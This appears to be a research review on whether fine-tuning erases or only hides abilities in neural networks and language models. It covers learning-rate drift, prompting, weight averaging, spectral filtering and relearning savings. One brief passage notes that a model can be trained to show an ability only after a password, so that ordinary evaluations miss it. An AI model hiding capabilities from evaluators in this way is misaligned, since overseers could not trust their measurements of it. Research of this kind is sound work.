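The data come from an artificial grammar with 24 symbols at each level. To generate a sequence, the grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below, and then replaces each of those with another pair. Four rounds of replacement produce a row of 16 tokens, and the model sees only these tokens. Each symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so the tokens always determine the symbols above them.

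Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and kept training on sequences that used only the other three. Writing one sequence takes 15 replacements, each with half as many options as before, so only one in 2¹⁵ of the original sequences, about one in 33,000, was still possible. The fine-tuning data contained no new pairs, and the deleted ones were never the right answer, like classes missing from a classifier's fine-tuning data.

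Three measurements track what happens to the deleted rules:

- The researchers let the model write sequences and count how often it uses a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it does so half the time.
- They take an allowed sequence, swap one pair for a deleted synonym, and compare the model's hidden states for the two versions. A similarity of 1 means that the model treats the synonyms as the same.
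- They test whether the model can predict an allowed last token after a context that relies heavily on deleted rules. To do this, it has to understand rules that it may no longer use itself.

The model soon stopped generating text with the deleted rules at all four levels of the grammar. But the similarity of the hidden states stayed close to 1, and the model still predicted the last token almost as well as knowing the grammar allows. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time. So for most of the run, the model could still read text that used the deleted rules, even though it had stopped generating such text.

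Prompts full of deleted rules didn't make the model use them again either. When the researchers supplied the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, the model nearly always finished it with kept rules, and the second half still fitted the first. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often didn't fit, but only when the first half contained deleted rules. So for a long time, tests with prompts like these would have missed an ability the model still had.

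The researchers also trained a linear probe on hidden states from sequences with only kept rules, then tested it on sequences that contained a deleted one. The probe therefore can't have learned the deleted rules by itself. Its results matched those of the similarity measure. Its eventual failure shows only that the model no longer represented deleted and kept synonyms in the same way. A probe trained on the deleted rules might still have detected them.

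### Why the output changes first

Deleted rules at the lowest level disappeared from the output first, and those at the top level disappeared last. The time rules at level ℓ took to disappear was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, so the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom one.

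Luo and colleagues trace this to the size of the training signal. If the features don't change, the first training step shifts the logits in proportion to the difference between the new and old probabilities of the next token. When two neighbouring tokens come from the same pair, about six different tokens could follow the first one before the deletion, each with a probability of 1/6. Afterwards, three of them have a probability of 1/3 and the other three have a probability of zero, so each probability changes by 1/6. Rules at higher levels connect tokens that are further apart, and the many possible replacements in between weaken the signal at any one token, which makes the change slower.

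The explanation is incomplete because a simplified network with fixed features matched the real network's timing only at the lowest level. It was slower at higher levels, so changes in the features must help suppress the higher-level rules even while the model still retains them.

The slow loss needs a different cause, and here the learning rate η gives a useful clue. The models trained with Adam, which rescales the updates so that each weight moves by about η at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the updates to a weight keep the same sign, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

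t ≈ d/η for updates that agree in sign

t ≈ (d/η)² for random updates

Suppose the output changes after 1,000 steps and the representations decay after a million. At a tenth of the learning rate, the output would take 10 times as long to change (10,000 steps), but the representations would last 100 times as long (100 million steps). At ten times the original rate, the two times would fall to 100 and 10,000 steps. A higher learning rate therefore shortens the period in which the ability is hidden but still intact.

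The grammar experiment matched both formulas across three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. When the researchers plotted the model's use of deleted rules against ηt, the curves for the three rates coincided, as did the curves for the hidden states against η²t. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their original values also followed the η²t pattern. This fits an account in which a consistent gradient suppresses the output, while accumulated noise from the random choice of training examples degrades the representations.

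Another possible explanation for the decay is that training keeps pushing the deleted rules down long after the model has stopped using them, and eventually destroys them. To rule this out, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was already more than 8 below the highest one. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before.

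The formulas also suggest why a low learning rate η should do less damage even when the output changes by the same amount. Changing the output takes about 1/η steps, and the random drift over that many steps is about η√(1/η), or √η. A tenfold cut in the learning rate should therefore reduce this drift by a factor of about three. This extrapolates from the grammar, but it agrees with what happens in larger models.

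### Weight decay and a pull toward the original weights

If drift causes the loss, then restricting the drift should prevent it. Luo and colleagues tried this by moving each weight a small fraction ηλ of the way back to its original value θ₀ at every step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Ordinary weight decay is the same rule with zero in place of θ₀, so it pulls the weights toward zero and away from their starting values. Either pull takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have its full effect. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

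Neither the pull toward the original weights nor weight decay changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output, since that happened long before 1/(ηλ) steps. A strong enough pull toward the original weights kept the probe accurate for the whole run, while the weakest only delayed its decline. Weight decay made the probe decline earlier when 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time the noise would have needed to cause the decline, and otherwise made little difference. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, weight decay also gradually erases old classes, but through a different mechanism.

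Pulling the weights back did little harm here because the model had nothing new to learn from the fine-tuning data. When there is something new to learn, pulling them back can interfere with learning it. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. A strong penalty almost froze the features, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. In networks that used replay, the features drifted steadily while accuracy on the old tasks stayed high. When Si and Qin penalized that drift directly, accuracy on the first task did not change but accuracy on new tasks fell.

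### How long relearning takes

Luo and colleagues tested how much of the ability was left by retraining copies of the model from different points in fine-tuning on the full grammar. They counted the steps until each copy used deleted rules 45% of the time, and compared this with the count for a network that started from random weights.

When relearning started between the fast change and the slow one, the model relearned the three upper levels much faster than the random network learned them, with the biggest advantage at the top level. From the latest starting point, the model kept its advantage only at the top level, and the lower three levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

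However, relearning had begun to slow down while the probe was still nearly perfect. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, which took more steps to undo. Relearning time alone would have made a hidden ability look erased, most clearly at the lowest level. That level was so easy to learn from random weights that relearning it took longer from every starting point, even when its representations were intact. These results also come from a single run, and a network trained only on the restricted grammar would have been a better comparison than a random one.

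### A model that forgets French

To make that better comparison, the researchers next trained a model with 34 million parameters on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, and then fine-tuned it on English alone.

French vanished from the model's output well before step 100. A test of whether the model still understood French compared its hidden states for French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two stayed distinct until about step 100 and then grew more alike. French context also stopped being useful around then. Early in fine-tuning, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next sentence as much as an English one did. By the end it barely helped, about as little as it helped a model that had never seen French.

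When the researchers resumed bilingual training from step 100, the model recovered its French almost at once. When they resumed it from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as a model trained only on English took to learn French. This is close to what this report defines as erasure. They found similar patterns when they fine-tuned on French and when they replaced French with Turkish, which shares much less structure with English. The representations also decayed in runs without weight decay.

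These amounts of fine-tuning are small compared with pretraining. At 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, the first 100 steps cover about 3.3 million tokens, equal to 0.1% of the pretraining text, and 1,000 steps cover 1%. The gap between losing French in the output and losing it inside the model is also much narrower than in the grammar experiment. This may be because English text always contains more to learn, so new material competes with French for the same weights, whereas the restricted grammar contained no new rules. Fine-tuning runs of a thousand steps are common, so the large gap in the grammar experiment doesn't guarantee that an ordinary run will stop before a capability is lost inside the model.

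It isn't clear how well this carries over to larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for programming, on Python files rewritten to use only one style of indentation or only one way of inserting values into text. They report a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases". They did not test relearning, and a formatting habit is much less to lose than a language.

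### Learning rate in larger language models

Several studies of larger models examine what increases the strength of fine-tuning, mostly for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Almost all measure only outputs, such as benchmark scores or how well the model predicts text, so they can't distinguish hidden capabilities from erased ones. The one partial exception is *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), which also measured how far the features moved but did not fit a probe.

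Researchers fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations, using a range of learning rates, and compared the results at the same training loss. Models trained at higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability, and their features had rotated further from those of the original model.

To explain this, they looked at the effect of a single step. As a step gets larger, the rotation grows in proportion, but the improvement in the loss grows more slowly. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 1°, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 0.15 and rotates them by 2°. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three small steps, which rotate the features by 3° in total, or two large ones, which rotate them by 4°. Rofin and colleagues take the extra rotation as a sign that the model has kept less of its knowledge. That may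 be true, but Si and Qin's replay networks performed well despite a lot of drift.

Most of the rotation happened early in fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a single step can make a model forget. The limit is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current examples, so at a fixed learning rate it halves when the loss falls from 4 to 1. The paper therefore proposes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones as it falls.

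The practical benefit of a low learning rate can be large. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models to do medical calculations and to match products with search queries. A learning rate of 0.000001 mostly gave about the same performance on the new task as rates 5 or 20 times higher, with much less damage to mathematics, programming and instruction following. They also derive a bound on the damage:

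increase in loss on general text ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement required on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the bound allows for some forgetting however small the steps are. In the experiments, a low learning rate did not always prevent forgetting. Adding a pull toward the original weights at this learning rate made little difference. Averaged over three models, it raised the general score from 69.2% to 69.7% and lowered the medical score from 53.4% to 50.6%.

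*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports an even clearer case in Qwen2.5-7B. Two fine-tuning runs differed by only one point on a test of using software tools, but the one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored nine points higher on older abilities. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones. This seems at odds with the grammar experiment, where greater distance was associated with greater loss of representations. A possible explanation is that much of the drop in these benchmarks came from the fast change in output, which needs only a small movement of the weights, but nobody has tested that here.

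A lower learning rate doesn't always preserve more of a model's other abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass over a set of reasoning examples lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. At one-fifth the learning rate, the score fell to 40.5%. The slower run also learned less, scoring 28.7% on competition mathematics against the faster run's 44.3%. A second pass at the lower rate raised the mathematics score to 39.0%, but instruction following only to 41.6%. The collapse and recovery that Palit and colleagues found suggests that the faster run may already have passed its low point. If so, lighter fine-tuning can leave more of an ability hidden than heavier fine-tuning.

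### Pretraining, capacity and scale

The same fine-tuning can also do more damage to one model than to another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was about 2% worse on several benchmarks. They did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

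They then pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise harmed models more the longer they had been pretrained. Random noise isn't biased toward particular answers, so this harm can't be the kind of bias toward recently trained classes that fine-tuning creates. It looks more like the slow process in the grammar experiment, although the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

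Rofin and colleagues attribute this growing fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves a model in which small changes to the weights have large effects on its predictions. In one 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting, feature drift and sensitivity to noise all rose sharply just when the pretraining learning rate came down. But this can't be the only cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models, and the ones pretrained for longer were still more fragile.

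The other explanation is that the model runs out of storage capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at most 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. Marek and colleagues trained models of this size on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalizing changes to their predictions on text similar to the pretraining data. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

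This argument for erasure is stronger than most that rest on output measurements. Hidden knowledge also takes up capacity, so a model with none to spare can't keep its English hidden while it learns Spanish. Larger models with the same pretraining loss forgot less, as the argument predicts. But the researchers inferred how much spare capacity the models had from their size and training, and did not measure what was still stored.

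In the same setup, lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Beyond that, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss without reducing forgetting further. The doubling matches the 1/η rule from the grammar experiment for changes driven by a consistent gradient. The plateau in forgetting suggests that some of it comes from that gradient rather than from noise, since the noise should keep shrinking as the steps get smaller.

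When Joshi and colleagues repeated their analysis on a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, some fine-tuning settings still caused severe forgetting, while others achieved similar gains with little or no forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training method may also matter. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses.

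The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's answers had changed on the new task. They measured this with the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs x:

KL = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀(y | x) and π(y | x) are the probabilities of answer y before and after fine-tuning. A small network shows why the two methods differ. It had learned to recognize clothing and to label digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as the label for an image of an even digit. Suppose it tends to label even digits 4 or 8. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, so the network's answers need to change little. Supervised examples that label every even digit 0 are also correct, but they force a much larger change.

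A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The researchers then worked out which correct labels required the smallest change and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers a model trains on, not from the method itself.

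Joshi and colleagues doubt that the difference between the methods is as large as it seems. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers, guided by a copy of the model that has seen the example solution. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the highest total performance on new and old tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

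| | Supervised, gain on new task | Supervised, loss on old tasks | Self-distillation, gain on new task | Self-distillation, loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Law | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning does about as well on science and tool use but clearly worse on law. Choosing its settings by new-task performance alone, as is common, would have raised its science score by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on old tasks by 7.1 points. In a separate comparison on general knowledge, a gentler supervised run matched reinforcement learning without noticeable forgetting. Training on a model's own answers therefore seems to make forgetting less likely across a wider range of settings, but it isn't the only way to avoid forgetting.

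Most of the damage in these results appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as a program, a mathematical solution or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense were much more stable. This hints that the model kept what it knew and became worse at producing a usable answer. However, the two groups of tests also cover different abilities, which could explain the gap. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats, which would show whether the knowledge was gone or only harder to elicit.

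## Recovery by changing the prompt or editing the weights

Changing the prompt can show that an ability survived fine-tuning. If the model answers a reworded question correctly, and the new wording doesn't give the answer away, the ability must still be in the model, because its weights haven't changed since fine-tuning. Editing the weights can also bring an ability back, but the edit itself may supply what fine-tuning erased.

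### When the model does the wrong task

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. When the input was unrelated to food, the original models flagged this 98.8% of the time, but the fine-tuned models did so only 22.6% of the time. Given the text "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model replied with an amount of carbohydrate. Fine-tuning had probably left the model able to tell a greeting from a meal but made it treat almost any input as a meal.

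Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that forgetting often works like this. Fine-tuning skews the model's guess about which task a prompt calls for and leaves its ability to do the task in place. In the two-step account of Jiang and colleagues, fine-tuning changes the first factor in this sum over the possible tasks θ, but not the second:

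P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) P(y | x, θ)

Suppose someone asks a model to translate a film review into French. The model treats this as a translation task with probability 0.95 and then translates correctly 80% of the time, so it succeeds on 76% of such requests. Fine-tuning it to label reviews as positive or negative might cut the first probability to 0.10. The success rate would then fall to 8%, even though the model would still translate correctly 80% of the time when it attempted the task. If rewording the request raised the first probability to 0.90, the success rate would rise to 72%.

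The hypothesis therefore suggests making the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data, by rewording it or writing it in another language. But a new language isn't always different enough, because habits learned from English data can carry over. When Tang, Hua and colleagues gave their models meal descriptions in other languages and asked them to answer in the same language, the share of answers that did so fell from 77.3% before fine-tuning to 1.9% after.

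Jiang and colleagues directly changed which task the model inferred. Besides subtracting the function vector of a recently trained task, they took the vector of an older task from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. This raised scores on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, by an average of 7.3 points in one training sequence. The added vector comes from outside the fine-tuned model, but it is the same for every question, so it can indicate the task without supplying any particular answer. The gain is slightly inflated because they tried five layers and reported the best.

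### Adding examples to the prompt

A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the question, which makes the task clearer. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from. Under an ordinary chat prompt, a model further trained on programming might answer a question about a US president and then add code, sometimes with the answer inside it. Few-shot prompts reduced this problem. Other programming models gave a number instead of the requested option letter. A scoring program can count such answers as wrong even if the model has retained the fact, and Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure of forgetting may partly reflect a failure to elicit what the models retained.

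They counted changes question by question, because an average can hide losses behind gains elsewhere. This creates a problem with multiple-choice tests, where some answers change from right to wrong by luck. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among k options, the expected share of such changes is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′)

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after training. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, 5.3% of the questions would change from right to wrong by luck, and the same share from wrong to right. A test that compares two prompts needs the same correction, since some of the answers that a new prompt appears to recover will be lucky guesses.

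Adding examples to the prompt can also lower a fine-tuned model's score. Jiang and colleagues trained four models on three sequences of tasks and tested each on four general benchmarks, with and without five examples in the prompt. In all 12 combinations, the average score fell more with the examples than without them. The most extreme case was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on classification tasks. Its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9% to 47.4% without examples, and from 58.9% to 24.2% with them, which is about the score from guessing among four endings. Someone who tested the model only with examples would have concluded that the ability was gone, although the same weights scored 47.4% without them.

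Jiang and colleagues think training distorted how the model infers a task from examples, pulling it toward its most recently learned task. This may explain why their results differ from those of Harmon and colleagues, whose examples mainly had to show the answer format. It makes sense to try several kinds of prompt and count the best result, with a correction for selecting it.

### Signalling a task or teaching it

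When a few-shot prompt restores an ability, the examples may have either reminded the model of the task or taught it. One way to tell is to randomize the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models on up to 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The models therefore got most of the benefit from something other than the pairing of inputs with labels.

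Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues took the example texts from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. The examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four cases, the examples still gave 92% to 100% of their usual benefit. In the fourth, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10% on classification, so it must have been learning something from how inputs were paired with labels.

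Larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, in which a model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. They measured the two separately on 16 classification datasets. To measure recognition, they used random labels. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, and the model could work out the task only from how inputs and numbers were paired.

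With random labels, accuracy was about the same for small and large models and did not improve with more examples. With arbitrary numbers, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, but the largest models improved steadily with more. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with real labels. The improvement was smaller on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

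Neither study used models that had forgotten anything, but the same controls would work on such models. If a fine-tuned model recovers when the examples have random labels, it must have kept the ability to match inputs with the right answers. If it recovers only with correct labels, it may be learning the rule from the prompt, especially if it is large. Giving the same prompt to a similar model that never had the ability would help show whether the prompt alone can teach it. That is more plausible for sorting reviews, which a model can learn from 16 examples, than for French, which requires many more.

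### Why a failed prompt shows little

If a model shows an ability again under a neutral prompt, the ability survived fine-tuning. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the ability may be gone or the researchers may not have found the right prompt. For example, a developer can train a model to show an ability only after a password, and ordinary prompts may then miss the ability even though it is fully intact.

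*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) gives an example of both outcomes. Sheikh took a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already solve competition mathematics and trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the frozen model, on the model's own correct solutions. One adapter was trained on 4,480 solutions once each, and the other, the drilled version, on 579 solutions about eight times each. With either adapter, the model solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained both adapters further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics, for 20 updates at a high learning rate.

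After this training, neither version wrote out its reasoning before answering unless the prompt made it do so. When Sheikh started the reply with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, the version that had seen each solution once still solved 94.7% of the problems, so its ability was intact. The drilled version solved only 59.3% with the same prompt, often because it stopped after a few lines or repeated itself.

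Sheikh tried two ways of keeping the model's reasoning going after further training on everyday instructions. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra accuracy that the drilled version had lost, and preventing it from ending its turn before it closed its reasoning recovered 43% of its loss. When the further training used puzzles with bare answers instead, the two methods recovered 6.5% and nothing. Sheikh had decided in advance to count recovery of less than half as lost ability, and all four results fell below that threshold. But just five updates of training on reasoning closed 98% of the gap between the two versions after the everyday instructions, and about as much after the puzzles, so the ability was still there and the prompts had failed to bring it out.

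### Averaging with the original weights

If no prompt works, someone who still has the original model can use it to repair the fine-tuned one. In the simplest repair, Tang, Hua and colleagues had the original model answer, giving it the fine-tuned model's reply as a draft to use unless it found concrete errors. Across 19 pairs of models, this recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability on average and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. The method is useful in practice, but the general ability comes from the original model, so the result can't show what the fine-tuned weights retained.

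Weight averaging is a less obvious version of the same problem. The method, known as WiSE-FT, takes each weight from a point between its original and fine-tuned values:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_fine-tuned

Suppose the logit of "Paris" for a question about France equals a single weight, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 0.3. The weight is 1 in the original model, and fine-tuning reduces it to 0. Averaging the two models (α = 0.5) raises the weight to 0.5, so "Paris" has the highest logit again even though the fine-tuned model had completely lost the fact.

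If averaging the original and fine-tuned weights restores the old ability and keeps the new one, then one set of weights can hold both. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses averaging as "a probe of reversibility". A model that matches images with text was fine-tuned to recognize 200 species of bird. On one measure, averaging its weights equally with the original weights raised its score on a held-out set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3, while its score on the fine-tuning birds barely changed (91.1 before averaging and 91.5 after). The result comes from a single run with one kind of model.

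Other attempts worked less well. *CFA* (2026) reports that in a small vision-language model trained to navigate, any shift toward the original weights reduced the new skill. Harmon and colleagues averaged three fine-tuned language models with their original versions. One improved slightly, but the other two got worse even with a small share of the original weights, one of them severely. The original model has the old abilities, so if mixing in its weights doesn't help, the two sets of weights probably no longer work together, and the failure is not evidence of erasure. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuned models had moved too far from the originals.

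### Filtering the update

Averaging shrinks every change from fine-tuning by the same proportion. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) tries to remove only the harmful changes. It assumes that the useful part of a weight update is concentrated in a few strong directions, while the rest is noise from the random choice of training examples. The training loss doesn't penalize this noise, so it can build up and damage other abilities. This buildup resembles the slow random drift in Luo and colleagues' artificial-grammar experiment.

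Their method, DG-Hard, treats each weight matrix separately:

1. It subtracts the original matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the update Δ.
2. It splits Δ into simple parts, as Palit and colleagues did with OLMo 2. A number called the singular value gives the size of each part.
3. It estimates the noise level from the median singular value and calculates a cutoff τ.
4. It discards every part whose singular value is not above τ, then adds the remaining parts back to the original matrix.

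The cutoff comes from the theory of random matrices. For an n × n matrix of pure noise with standard deviation σ, singular values stay below about 2σ√n when n is large. The cutoff that best separates a few strong parts from such noise is slightly higher, at (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.31σ√n. With σ estimated from the median, this becomes

τ ≈ 2.858 × median singular value

If an update had singular values of 9, 4, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the median would be 1.2 and the cutoff about 3.4, so only the parts with values 9 and 4 would remain. The procedure needs no data or training.

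Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, separately on each of seven tasks, and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. In the worst case, training on medical questions lowered a model's accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The table shows what percentage of these losses each method recovered, and what percentage of the gains and of the performance on the fine-tuning task it kept.

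| | Losses recovered | Incidental gains kept | Fine-tuning task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Averaging (WiSE-FT) | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Pruning the update (FAPM) | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

DG-Hard's main advantage over averaging is that it keeps more of the gains. The two methods recovered about as much of the losses overall, but averaging recovered more on the four scores that had fallen by more than 20 points. If the damage came specifically from the weak parts of the update, DG-Hard should have recovered clearly more than averaging, because it removes those parts. The results therefore give only modest support to the noise explanation.

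Palit and colleagues restored old facts with the opposite edit, removing the strongest part of each update. Both results can be right because the models, the fine-tuning data and the lost abilities all differed. So success with either edit doesn't establish where fine-tuning damage usually lies.

Recovery with DG-Hard also isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept an ability, because the method uses the original weights. Its cutoff is above the median, so it always discards at least half of the parts of the weight change. The repaired matrix therefore acts exactly like the original for at least half of the possible input directions. If fine-tuning had destroyed something in those directions, the repair would copy it back from the original weights. The same limitation applies to recovered safety training. After one of the models was fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, its refusal rate for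 harmful requests fell from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0% without using any safety data.

### A repair learned from other models

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small side network. The side network reads the model's activations at several layers and calculates a correction s, which it adds to the final features h just before the head:

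h′ = h + λ(x) s

The gate λ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it toward 1 for general questions and toward 0 for questions from the fine-tuning domain, where the model should behave as before.

The researchers fine-tuned two base models on 12 domains and trained a side network for each of nine domains. They then trained another network, the generator, to produce side networks from a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, which records how the model's average activations on 150 general prompts differ from the base model's. For the three remaining domains, the generator produced a side network in one step, without examples from those domains.

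On 15 general benchmarks, these repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score, up from about 82% before the repair, based on the paper's scores. They also kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average domain score.

Some of the improvement clearly comes from the repair's own training data. The side networks and the generator learned from thousands of labelled training examples for the same 15 benchmarks, or close substitutes, and some repaired models did better than the base model. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4%. It scored 59.9% after fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and 70.4% with the repair. Restoring what the base model could do wouldn't explain a score that high, so the repair must have taught the model something about the test or how to answer it.

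The mathematics results look more like real recovery. After fine-tuning on requests to a digital assistant, the same base model scored 0% on competition mathematics. The repair raised its score to 35.8%, close to the original 39.3%. The side network has fewer than 10 million parameters, about 0.13% of the main model, so it's unlikely to have learned that much mathematics by itself. The frozen weights probably still contained most of the skill, and the side network made it usable.

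A control with one shared repair makes the overall gain harder to interpret. When every fine-tuned Qwen model got the same side network, with no fingerprint, the average general score was only 2.2 points lower than with tailored repairs. The full method had gained about 7 points, so roughly two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on how the particular model had changed. Different kinds of fine-tuning may all hide abilities in a similar way, for instance by making answers too short, or the side network may itself be good at these benchmarks.

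*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) uses a control that could separate these explanations. It corrects the final predictions of fine-tuned language models, fits the same kind of correction to the original models, and counts only the fine-tuned models' extra gain over the originals. The equivalent control for HyperRepair would be to train a side network for the base model on the same examples. If the base model's science score also rose to about 70%, that improvement would be due to teaching, and only what the fine-tuned model gained beyond that could count as recovery.

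## Retraining on a few examples

Researchers can also train a model again on the ability it has lost and count the steps this takes. If the model relearns much faster than a similar model learns for the first time, it must have kept something useful. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this reasoning in 1885, in experiments on his own memory. He found that he could relearn forgotten material in less time than it had first taken him. Psychologists call the reduction savings. For a neural network, we can define it as

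savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps for a matched model that never learned)

Savings are close to zero for an erased capability and close to one for one that returns almost at once. They can also be negative, as they were at the lowest level of Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognizers on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted into a new country. In one case, after training on German and then 4,000 steps of French, the old German decoder was 25.9% accurate on German. It scored 25.4% on shuffled inputs, so it was getting almost no information from the speech.

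When the researchers later retrained these models on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only ever learned French. The savings, meaning the fraction of steps saved, were therefore about 0.14.

Any earlier language might have helped, so Plantinga and colleagues also tested models that had learned English before French. The models that once knew German needed 12.8% fewer steps than the English-first models. On the same scale, the English-first models needed about 983 steps, so early English saved less than 2% and the rest of the advantage came from German. The network kept a trace of German, but relearning the language still took 86% of the training that a newcomer to German needs, so the German was much closer to erased than to hidden.

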